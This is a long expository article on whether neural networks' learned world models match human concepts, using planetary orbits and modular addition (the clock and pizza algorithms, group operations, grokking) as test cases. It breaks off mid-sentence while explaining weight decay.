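# Whether the World Models Learned by Neural Networks Match Human Concepts: Modular Arithmetic and Astrophysics as Test Cases

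## What it means for a network's world model to match a human concept

In machine learning, a world model is a system's internal model of some domain, on which its predictions depend. Neural networks can learn to predict a domain very accurately without being told how it works, and researchers disagree about how closely what they learn resembles human concepts of it. Planetary motion has become a standard test case. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that forecast simulated orbits almost perfectly, but concluded that it had not learned Newton's law of gravitation. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced that failure to particular training choices and argued that a network of the same general type can learn either Newton's law or Kepler's older account of orbits as ellipses.

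Nobody disputes that the forecasts are accurate. The open question is what else a network must do to count as having learned about gravity. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that opponents in such debates largely talk past each other because they share no account of understanding. Much of the confusion clears up once we ask how the network is supposed to match the human concept.

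### Networks, training and representations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as a planet's recent coordinates, passes it through a series of layers, and outputs another list, such as the planet's next coordinates. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds more parameters, and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero.

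Training gradually adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples, the training data. Researchers measure accuracy on separate, held-out examples because a network with enough parameters can memorize its training data. Accuracy on the held-out examples sometimes becomes high only long after the network has fitted the training data, a delay known as grokking. High held-out accuracy shows that the network has learned some regularity, but not which one.

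Each layer between a network's input and output produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat the activations for a given input as a vector, a point in a space of many dimensions, and call it the network's representation of that input. Engineers do not decide in advance what these numbers should stand for, so researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether a network represents, say, the distance between a planet and its sun.

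### States and a mapping

Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of possible states of the domain and a mapping φ that assigns each input x to one of those states. A task fits the world model when the right answer y depends on x only through its state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. Inputs mapped to the same state therefore have the same answer, however different they look.

Clock arithmetic gives a small example. The sum of a and b modulo p is the position where a clock hand stops if it starts at a and moves forward b hours on a dial numbered from 0 to p − 1. With p = 7, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2, because the hand returns to 0 after 6. The inputs are pairs of numbers, the states are the positions on the dial, and the mapping sends each pair to the position where the hand stops. For p = 7, it sorts 49 pairs into 7 states of 7 pairs each. For example, (5, 4), (6, 3) and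 (1, 1) all map to state 2. A table with 49 separate entries would give the same answers without using any states.

According to Kepler's first law, each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two foci. An ellipse is a stretched circle, and the foci are two points inside it whose distances to any point on the curve add up to the same total. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant of nature, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Together with Newton's laws of motion, which give the acceleration that a force produces, this law implies Kepler's ellipses and also helps explain the flight of cannonballs and the tides.

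In Newton's account, the state at a given moment consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, and the mapping takes a record of past positions to those quantities. Kepler's account suggests a different state: the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and the planet's place on it. For one planet and a sun of known mass, either description can be calculated from the other, provided Kepler's also includes the planet's direction of travel. A list of states therefore cannot distinguish Kepler from Newton. The two accounts differ in what is easy to calculate from the state and in how the next state is calculated from the present one. Vafa and colleagues allow for this by including in their definition a set of admissible functions g, which might contain, for instance, only functions that change gradually as the state changes. The narrower that set, the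 more it matters which quantities make up the state.

Many people use the term "world model" more loosely. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used the name for an entire predictive network and trained a much smaller network on top of it to choose actions. Google uses the label for Project Genie, which generates an explorable scene from a picture or a short piece of text, according to Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world*. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus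 on what the term means. One classification it discusses covers renderers that produce images, simulators that predict how states change, and planners that propose actions.

In the loose sense, a network has a world model if it predicts or simulates well. The strict sense sets conditions on the network's internals, or at least on how it treats inputs that share a state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a predictive network like Ha and Schmidhuber's need not contain a world model by their stricter definition. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, make a similar point about video generators, whose footage can look physically right even if the network doesn't track the objects in it. They also want a world model to include the rules by which states change over time. Li and colleagues leave those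 rules out, which suits modular addition, where nothing changes over time.

### Four kinds of match

Suppose two residents of a city, Ines and Tom, give directions to strangers. Ines works out each route from a mental map. Tom has memorised several thousand routes, turn by turn. So far, their directions have been identical and correct for every trip anyone has asked about.

Tom and Ines give the same outputs on the tested inputs, so researchers would call them functionally equivalent on those inputs, whatever happens inside them. This kind of match is the easiest to check, but it establishes the least. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. It never errs, yet few people would say that it has a model of the game. A program can even score well without tracking the state of the game at all. *Evaluating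 the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal as long as its column still has room. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will propose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The difficulty remains even when agreement is perfect. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. In units where both forces produce an inward acceleration of 1 at distance 1, a body that starts at that distance, moving sideways at speed 1, follows the same circle under either law and is at the same position at every instant. Even an endless, noiseless recording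 of that orbit could not be used to tell which force was at work, because the body stays at distance 1, where the forces are equal. If the body is instead released from rest at distance 2, gravity pulls it inward with an acceleration of 1/4, and the spring-like force with an acceleration of 2.

If someone stops Tom halfway through a trip and asks which corner he is standing on, he can only report that he has reached the fifth line of route 812. An observer could turn that into a location only with a list giving the corner for every line of every route, and then most of the geography would be in the observer's list. Ines gives the same directions as Tom, but she can point to the spot, which makes her state readable in a way that his is not.

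Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a quantity, such as a planet's distance from its sun, can be read from a network's representation. They freeze the trained network, record its activations on many inputs, and fit a linear map (in effect, a weighted sum of the activations) to predict the quantity. If the map also gives the right values on new inputs, the quantity is readable from the representation. The probe has to be simple because a powerful enough decoder could compute the distance itself from whatever raw information the activations still carried, and its success would reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues therefore require the function from activations to states to come from a class of simple functions fixed beforehand.

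Suppose next that Tom's memorised routes include street names, such as "left at Mill Street, right at the bridge". Anyone listening in on his thoughts could tell where he is at each step, but Tom doesn't use the names. He turns left because the next line is "left", and he would make the same turns if someone swapped two street names in his memory. Ines's directions, by contrast, would change if someone moved the corresponding mark on her map. So a state can be readable without playing any part in the computation, and a probe alone cannot show whether it plays a part.

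The corresponding experiment on a network is a causal intervention. Researchers change an activation, for instance by overwriting it with the value it would have for a different state, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if its state determines the network's whole output, and causal in a weaker sense if it determines some aspect of the output. They doubt that anyone will find a causally complete model in a large chatbot, but say it may be possible in networks trained on modular addition.

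Whether two computations count as the same depends on how finely one describes them. One person might add 5 and 4 modulo 7 by getting 9 and subtracting 7, while another starts at 5 on a dial numbered 0 to 6 and counts forward four places. Both get 2, but by different steps. Either method is acceptable to someone who cares only that the network computes the sum, but predicting its mistakes may require knowing the steps. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) emphasises this internal kind of match, arguing that attributing understanding to an AI model is fundamentally a claim about its internal organisation.

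Finally, suppose Tom gives up his routes and plans every trip from a map, as Ines does. A visitor then asks them both a new kind of question, which of two squares lies further north, and gives them a few answered examples. Ines checks her map. Tom has only ever used his map to trace routes. He notices that in every example the right answer was the square with more turns on the way from the station, so he chooses squares by that rule. His rule is a heuristic, which means it works on a limited range of cases without computing the quantity in question. He and Ines perform the same computation on the old task but extrapolate differently on the new one.

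Ines and Tom settled on different rules that both fit the visitor's examples because they have different inductive biases. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency towards certain kinds of function when the data leave several possible. Every learner has one, because a finite set of examples never determines the answer for inputs outside it. Vafa and colleagues expose a network's bias by fine-tuning it, which means training an already trained network further on a new task, changing its weights. They fine-tune on many small datasets and check each time whether the network's answers on other inputs depend on the state in the way the proposed world model requires.

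The new task for an orbit network might be to predict the force on the planet at each point of its path. Researchers can then apply symbolic regression, which automatically searches combinations of operations such as addition, division and sines for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs. If the network applies Newton's law, a search using the masses, the distances and the network's force predictions should return a formula proportional to m₁m₂/r².

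Kepler's and Newton's accounts of orbits differ in which new questions they can answer. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a spectrum of models proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, ordered by the questions each can help to answer. It runs from a table of stored answers to a map of the solar system, then an orrery (a clockwork model whose planets move), and finally a simulator that computes forces. An orrery can show where Earth and Mercury will be relative to each other tomorrow, but finding out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires the simulator. A network that had learned Kepler's ellipses would be like the orrery. It would hold a real human concept that is good for forecasting, but that concept would not answer the question about a heavier Sun.

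These four kinds of match are not strictly ordered. A network could extrapolate as Newton's law requires while encoding the state in a non-linear form that no linear probe detects. Researchers also differ over where to look. Li and colleagues examine the inside of the network, because the tic-tac-toe table shows that a system can be accurate without a world model. Vafa and colleagues prefer to test behaviour on new tasks, because the internals of large models are hard to interpret and may not reflect what a model does with new data. Their test also gives the same result however the network encodes the state. A test of extrapolation would also catch the table, which would fail on a new task. But fine-tuning alters the network, so a poor result afterwards may partly reflect the extra training.

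### Two domains with known answers

All four comparisons require a known set of states and a known mapping to compare the network with. Nobody can write these down in full for most of what people want networks to learn, such as the meaning of sentences or the folding of proteins. Modular addition and planetary motion are among the exceptions, and both Vafa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues give the known ground truth as a reason for working on such problems. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa said he hopes that a training method that does well on these problems will deserve more confidence on problems where the truth is unknown.

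Data are also easy to generate. A computer can list every pair of numbers modulo p and simulate as many solar systems as anyone wants, so a shortage of examples need not be the explanation when a network misses the rule. The domains also complement each other because modular addition has a finite number of cases and orbits do not. With p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs, so one can check whether a network's outputs match on every pair, and the only remaining question is how the network computes them. With orbits, there are always other distances, masses and questions to test, and there are two well-known human accounts that a network's model could match.

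Even a large supply of simulated data can be the wrong data. Vafa and colleagues left the planets' weak pull on one another out of their simulations, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. Kepler's account forecasts all such orbits correctly, however many a network sees. Real planets do pull on one another, which makes their orbits depart slightly from ellipses, and these departures give Newton's law an advantage even for forecasting.

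Results from these domains also do not automatically carry over to messier ones. The measures that Vafa and colleagues proposed in 2024 apply only to domains with a finite set of states and exact rules for moving between them, which they give as their main limitation. Every test of this sort also requires the researcher to supply a candidate concept. If a network fails to match Newton's law, the test rules out that concept but does not show what the network uses instead.

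The choice of candidate can matter as much as the result. Gupta and Pruthi borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a vast arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. A world model whose states record which dominoes are standing would predict this correctly, but its explanation would be that the neighbouring dominoes did not fall either. Its states would not include the explanation a person would want, which is that 641 is prime.

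## How trained networks add numbers modulo a prime

The method taught in school for finding 3 + 5 modulo 7 is to add the numbers to get 8, then subtract 7 to get 1. Small neural networks learn to give the same answer, but in the networks that researchers have analyzed in detail, nothing corresponds to the 8 or to the subtraction. These networks represent each number as points on circles and compute with sines and cosines. Researchers largely agree about the circles, but disagree about what the networks do next and whether the solutions found so far are several algorithms or one.

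### The clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the procedure below, later named the "clock algorithm", in a network trained on addition modulo 113.

The procedure starts from a whole number k, the frequency. It places each number a on a circle of radius 1 at angle 2πka/p, with coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). A sine or cosine of this form is called a Fourier feature of a. With p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers 0 to 6 lie around the circle in order, 51.4° apart. With k = 2, each number is two places after the previous one, so the order becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Frequency 3 gives another order, and frequencies 4 to 6 give mirror images of the first three. Because 7 is prime, no two numbers share a point at any of these frequencies.

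Adding two numbers means adding their angles, as on the clock dial. At frequency 1, the number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1.

The network holds coordinates, though, and not angles. It has to get the coordinates of the summed angle from those of the two separate ones, and two identities from school trigonometry say how. Writing w for 2πk/p:

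cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The points for 3 and 5 are (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97). Applying the identities to them gives (0.62, 0.78), the point for 1.

In the last step the network gives every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. The score is cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. A third identity makes it easy to compute:

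cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For each c the values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this is just a weighted sum of two numbers the network already has.

One frequency is enough in principle. At frequency 1, the right answer to 3 + 5 scores 1 and its neighbours 0 and 2 score about 0.62. But the lead shrinks as p grows. With p = 113 the neighbours score 0.998, and a little noise could tip the result. Adding up the scores from several frequencies helps because each frequency puts different numbers next to the right answer:

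| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. For a wrong answer, the cosines at frequencies 0 to 6 sum to zero because seven evenly spaced points on a circle average to its centre. Frequency 0 contributes 1, so the other six together contribute −1, and frequencies 1 to 3 contribute half of that.

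### Finding the algorithm in a trained network

Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer with no circles built into it. A transformer is a type of network that reads a sequence of symbols, here a, b and an equals sign. Its attention mechanism passes information between positions, in amounts that depend on the input. This transformer had a single layer with four attention units and 512 neurons, and it started by looking up a learned list of 128 numbers for each symbol. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. It answered nearly all the others correctly, but only after a long delay, which the next section discusses.

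They first applied a Fourier transform to the learned lists, which rewrites each list of values as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies appeared with any strength, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

If the network follows the clock algorithm, the cosine and sine of the summed angle should be readable from its neurons. The output scores depended almost entirely on ten weighted sums of neuron activations, two for each of five frequencies w. The predicted cosine or sine explained 93 to 98% of the variance in each sum. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the output scores across all inputs and candidate answers.

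The researchers then deleted individual frequencies from the output scores. Deleting any one of the five sharply raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the remainder was mostly noise. In the neurons, keeping only the ten weighted sums halved the loss, and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

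This is strong evidence for the beginning and the end of the algorithm. The network depends on circles at five frequencies, and its neurons represent the summed angle in a form that the output uses. The evidence is weaker for the middle, where the identities require products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). Most of a network's operations are weighted sums, which cannot multiply two inputs. Nanda and colleagues attributed the products to the attention mechanism and the neurons jointly, and most later debate about modular addition concerns this step.

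### The pizza algorithm

Attention can multiply two quantities that depend on the input, because it scales one by the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this ability by fixing the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally. The network still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly, but it used a different method, which they named the pizza algorithm.

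It begins with the same circles. The network then takes the midpoint of the two points, which requires only addition. By another pair of school identities, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The bracket is a point on the circle at half the summed angle. The factor in front depends on the difference between a and b and determines how far the midpoint lies from the centre. If the factor is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre from that point.

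Four unordered pairs add up to 1 modulo 7: 0 + 1, 2 + 6, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4. At frequency 1, their midpoints all lie on one straight line through the centre. The midpoint for 3 + 5 is (−0.56, −0.27), in the direction 205.7°, and the midpoint for 0 + 1 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 25.7°. Every other answer has its own line. The lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza, and the network has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

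To do that, it must give the same result whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. Doubling the angle has this effect, because twice 25.7° is 51.4°, and twice 205.7° is 411.4°, which is 51.4° again, the position of 1. Doubling an angle exactly would take multiplication, but |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Absolute values are easy for the network to compute because its neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

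For 3 + 5, the difference between the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates is 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.38. The point (0.29, 0.38) lies in the direction 52.7°, which is close enough to 51.4°, the direction of the answer 1, for 1 to score highest. Real networks are more accurate than this two-term version. In one that Zhong and colleagues fully analyzed, 44 neurons served a single circle and closely reproduced the doubled angle.

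The final score for each c is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and that factor is the weakness of the method. When two numbers stand almost opposite each other, their midpoint falls near the centre, where all the slices meet. At frequency 1 the right answer to 3 + 5 scores 0.62 and its neighbours 0.39. For 2 + 6, which has the same answer, the scores are only 0.22 and 0.14. Several circles again help, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another:

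| Strength of the signal | 4 + 4 | 0 + 1 | 3 + 5 | 2 + 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variance in a one-circle network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

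### What makes a network switch

Both algorithms reach perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues devised two other measures to tell them apart. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score of an answer responds to a small change in the vector for a and to the same change in the vector for b. In the pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so the responses are identical. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing the vector for a depends on the vector for b. The network with fixed attention had a symmetricity of 99%, and a comparable network with ordinary attention had 33%.

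The second measure, distance irrelevance, ranges from 0, when the right answer's score depends only on a − b, to 1, when a − b does not affect it. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

The researchers then trained many networks with attention set at different points between fixed and fully adjustable. As attention got stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from learning pizzas to learning clocks. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn clocks. The researchers argue that this is because widening a network strengthens the layers that add vectors more than it strengthens attention. Consistent with this, a very wide network with ordinary attention learned a pizza.

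Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither method. Only 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers had number vectors that met their strict test for circles, and with two to four layers the share was 6 to 12%. In some of the rest, the number vectors lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The researchers did not work out how those networks add.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. They start from a typical neuron's input before ReLU, cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where training sets the shifts φ₁ and φ₂ for each neuron. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together carry only the coordinates of the midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons carry the positions of a and b separately.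 The neurons don't receive the summed angle in either case, although attention should already have computed it in a clock.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Before ReLU, its neurons at one frequency showed the same disc of midpoints as the published pizza network, and two coordinates explained more than 99% of their variation. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of attention gave almost indistinguishable results on this point. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not arise naturally.

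Most of Nanda and colleagues' findings still hold. They read the summed angle from the neurons after ReLU, and a network that starts from midpoints can produce it there. But the multiplication happens in the neurons rather than in attention. The two kinds of network still differ widely in how their scores behave (0.17 versus 0.85), though this now looks more like a difference of degree within one method. The older account remains the usual one, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives trigonometric identities as the algorithm that such networks learn.

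### Majority voting among neurons

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how many neurons together get every sum right when a single neuron adds poorly. The paper studied a network without attention that had 512 neurons and added modulo 23. After training, each neuron's incoming weights formed a wave of one frequency with some shift φ, and its outgoing weights formed a wave of the same frequency with a shift of exactly 2φ.

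They also replaced ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel across many neurons. Only the |x|/2 terms, which are the same for x and −x, affect the output, as in the pizza algorithm.

Squares are easier to handle than absolute values, so He and colleagues used squares in their analysis. Each neuron then adds three waves to the scores. One peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise, with peaks that depend on the neuron's shift φ. Among neurons with the same frequency, the shifts spread evenly around the circle, so the noise waves cancel and the useful waves add up. Summing over frequencies then sharpens the peak, as in the clock table. He and colleagues call this majority voting, because each neuron gives high scores to several answers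 and the network outputs the one that scores highly across neurons with different frequencies and shifts.

The result still contains the pizza factor, now squared. Multiplying it out produces two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, that are half as high as the true one. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the false peaks fall on 6 and 3 (since 10 − 7 = 3). Up to a common factor, the correct answer, 1, scores 2.5, the answers 3 and 6 score 0.75, and the rest score −1. The network still answers correctly, and as its weights grow during training, the gap widens until nearly all the probability goes to the answer 1.

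This derivation assumes that every possible frequency has the same number of neurons. That roughly fits the network modulo 23, which used all 11 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of 56. A neuron's final frequency depends on its random starting weights. All frequencies in the neuron grow at first, but the one whose incoming and outgoing weights start out strongest and best aligned outgrows the others.

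### The dispute over permutations

In mathematics, a group is a set with a suitable rule for combining any two elements into a third. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. So do the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means carrying out one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on this second group to see whether the clock algorithm was a special case of a more general algorithm.

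They proposed that it was. Each element of a group can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation, in a sense unrelated to a network's activations. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The sum of the diagonal entries is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is right. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the diagonal sum is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock's score. In the main network they studied, the diagonal sums for just two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores.

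Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same network design but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in one simple case, the distinction between odd and even reorderings. Their networks seemed instead to track where individual objects end up.

Two shuffles in a row take the first card to the fifth place if the first shuffle puts that card in the place from which the second shuffle fills the fifth. In Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron receives one number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) for the place in the first shuffle, and the negative of such a number for the place in the second. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places agree, so the neuron can fire only if the card did not go to the fifth place. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings of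 five cards. The set of all reorderings that take a given card to a given place is an example of a coset, and over 99% of the neurons in 228 trained networks responded at least partly according to which cosets the shuffles belonged to.

Stander and colleagues also tested the idea by altering the network's computation. Reversing the sign of one of the two incoming numbers cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, because the two numbers still cancelled. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. They argued that most of the evidence that the network multiplies matrices fits cosets equally well. A network that counts how many cosets two reorderings share will produce scores that correlate with the matrices' diagonal sums, whether or not it multiplies any matrices.

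Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both sides had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. The case of four objects shows how the two descriptions are compatible. Each of the 24 ways to reorder the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the four corners of a tetrahedron. Each rotation or reflection can be written as a matrix, and those that take one given corner to another form a coset. Wu and colleagues found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of a network trained on this group.

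They also set a stricter test than intervention. If an explanation is right, it should let one prove a minimum accuracy for the network faster than by trying every input. For five objects, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The coset explanation alone gave no guarantee for any of them. Their own explanation also failed for roughly half of the networks, many of which, on inspection, did not follow it.

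Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and they got similar results. This considerably weakens the original experiments as evidence for the coset explanation. An intervention can refute an explanation, but a result that matches the explanation's prediction equally supports any other explanation that predicts the same result.

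### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

Cosets may unify all these findings. The Chinese remainder theorem lets one work modulo a product such as 91 = 7 × 13 by working modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. For example, the numbers that leave remainder 3 on division by 7 form one coset (3, 10, 17 and so on), and those that leave remainder 10 on division by 13 form another (10, 23, 36 and so on). The only number below 91 in both cosets is 10.

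A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't help. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that are close together on the circle for some frequency. ReLU sets a neuron's output to zero over part of the circle, so an active neuron narrows the answer down to such a group. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the numbers closest to the answer are {0, 1, 2} at frequency 1, {4, 1, 5} at frequency 2, and {3, 1, 6} at frequency 3. Only 1 is in all three groups. On this view, clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm.

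Part of the support comes from testing a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that this number need grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, their bound gives at least an 87% chance that, with five randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer scores more than 0.5 higher than every wrong one. The frequency counts they measured in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve across a wide range of moduli. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no learned number vectors, which used every frequency. The researchers do not know why.

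They also replaced neurons with the waves their account predicts, in networks with one to four layers and under many training settings. Accuracy stayed at 100% in a large share of cases. In transformers, the layers after the first needed an extra term, a wave in a + b, which is the quantity the clock algorithm computes. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured the frequencies that give exact cosets.

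The evidence for a common pattern is good, but the Chinese remainder theorem is an analogy for it rather than an exact description. In the theorem, each remainder discards information, and only the combination determines the answer. On a circle with a prime number of points, one position already determines the answer, and extra frequencies help by increasing the correct answer's lead over the others. The account is also broad enough to cover nearly any network that combines waves of several frequencies, so it does little to explain the step where clocks and pizzas differ. McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to permutations and other groups, and they did not test the groups in between.

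### How close this comes to human arithmetic

The networks match the intended abstraction if it is just the function that sends each pair of numbers to its sum modulo p, but not if it includes the schoolbook method. Their method is closer to using several of the dials from the previous section at once, with the numbers in a different order on each.

The networks' methods are still built from mathematics people already knew. The angle identities are standard trigonometry, and splitting a function on the numbers modulo p into waves is a standard technique. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of their general algorithm, but they assembled it from textbook facts about groups. The pizza algorithm was a new procedure, but a reader who knows school trigonometry can follow every step. Familiarity with this mathematics also helped the researchers find the solution. Nanda and colleagues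 found five frequencies in a table of learned numbers by applying an existing tool, the Fourier transform.

The fourth kind of match, how a network extrapolates to new questions, hardly applies to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' network has a separate input symbol for each number from 0 to 112, so it can't be given 114 or a different modulus. It can only extrapolate to pairs of these numbers that were left out of its training data.

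The method of addition affects where mistakes are likely. Someone who adds and then subtracts p is most likely to slip when the total reaches p and they have to subtract. On a circle, that total is no different from any other. A pizza network is weakest on pairs that are nearly opposite each other, such as 2 and 6 at frequency 1. A tester would think to check these pairs only after learning how the network adds.

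## What grokking does and does not show

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had fitted its training pairs by about epoch 1,400, an epoch being one pass through the training data. It got most other pairs wrong until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers define grokking by this pattern of an early rise in accuracy on the training examples and a much later rise on held-out examples. The definition does not cover how the network gets its answers, so grokking does not by itself show that the network has found the concept behind the task, even though the late rise resembles a student finally understanding.

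### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the pattern in small transformers trained to fill in the blanks in tables of operations such as addition and division. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. (Modulo 7, for example, 5/3 is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 7 = 5.) The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed almost no improvement before step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to become equally accurate.

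The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table for combining reorderings of five objects, removing another 1% of the data made it take 40 to 50% longer to generalise. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training entries and the held-out entries rose more or less together. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training entries but could not fill in the rest of the table in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

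### Why a general rule replaces memorised answers

Weight decay helped more than any other change to training that Power and colleagues tried. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain grokking. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents that explanation as one that has made successful predictions.

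They use the word "circuit" for a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into scores, and they suppose that two circuits can coexist in one network. One stores the answers to the training pairs, and the other computes answers by a general rule. Both get the training pairs right, but training does not stop there. The loss keeps falling as the right answer's score pulls further ahead of the others, and a bigger lead takes bigger weights. With weight decay, training therefore minimises

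loss on the training pairs + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

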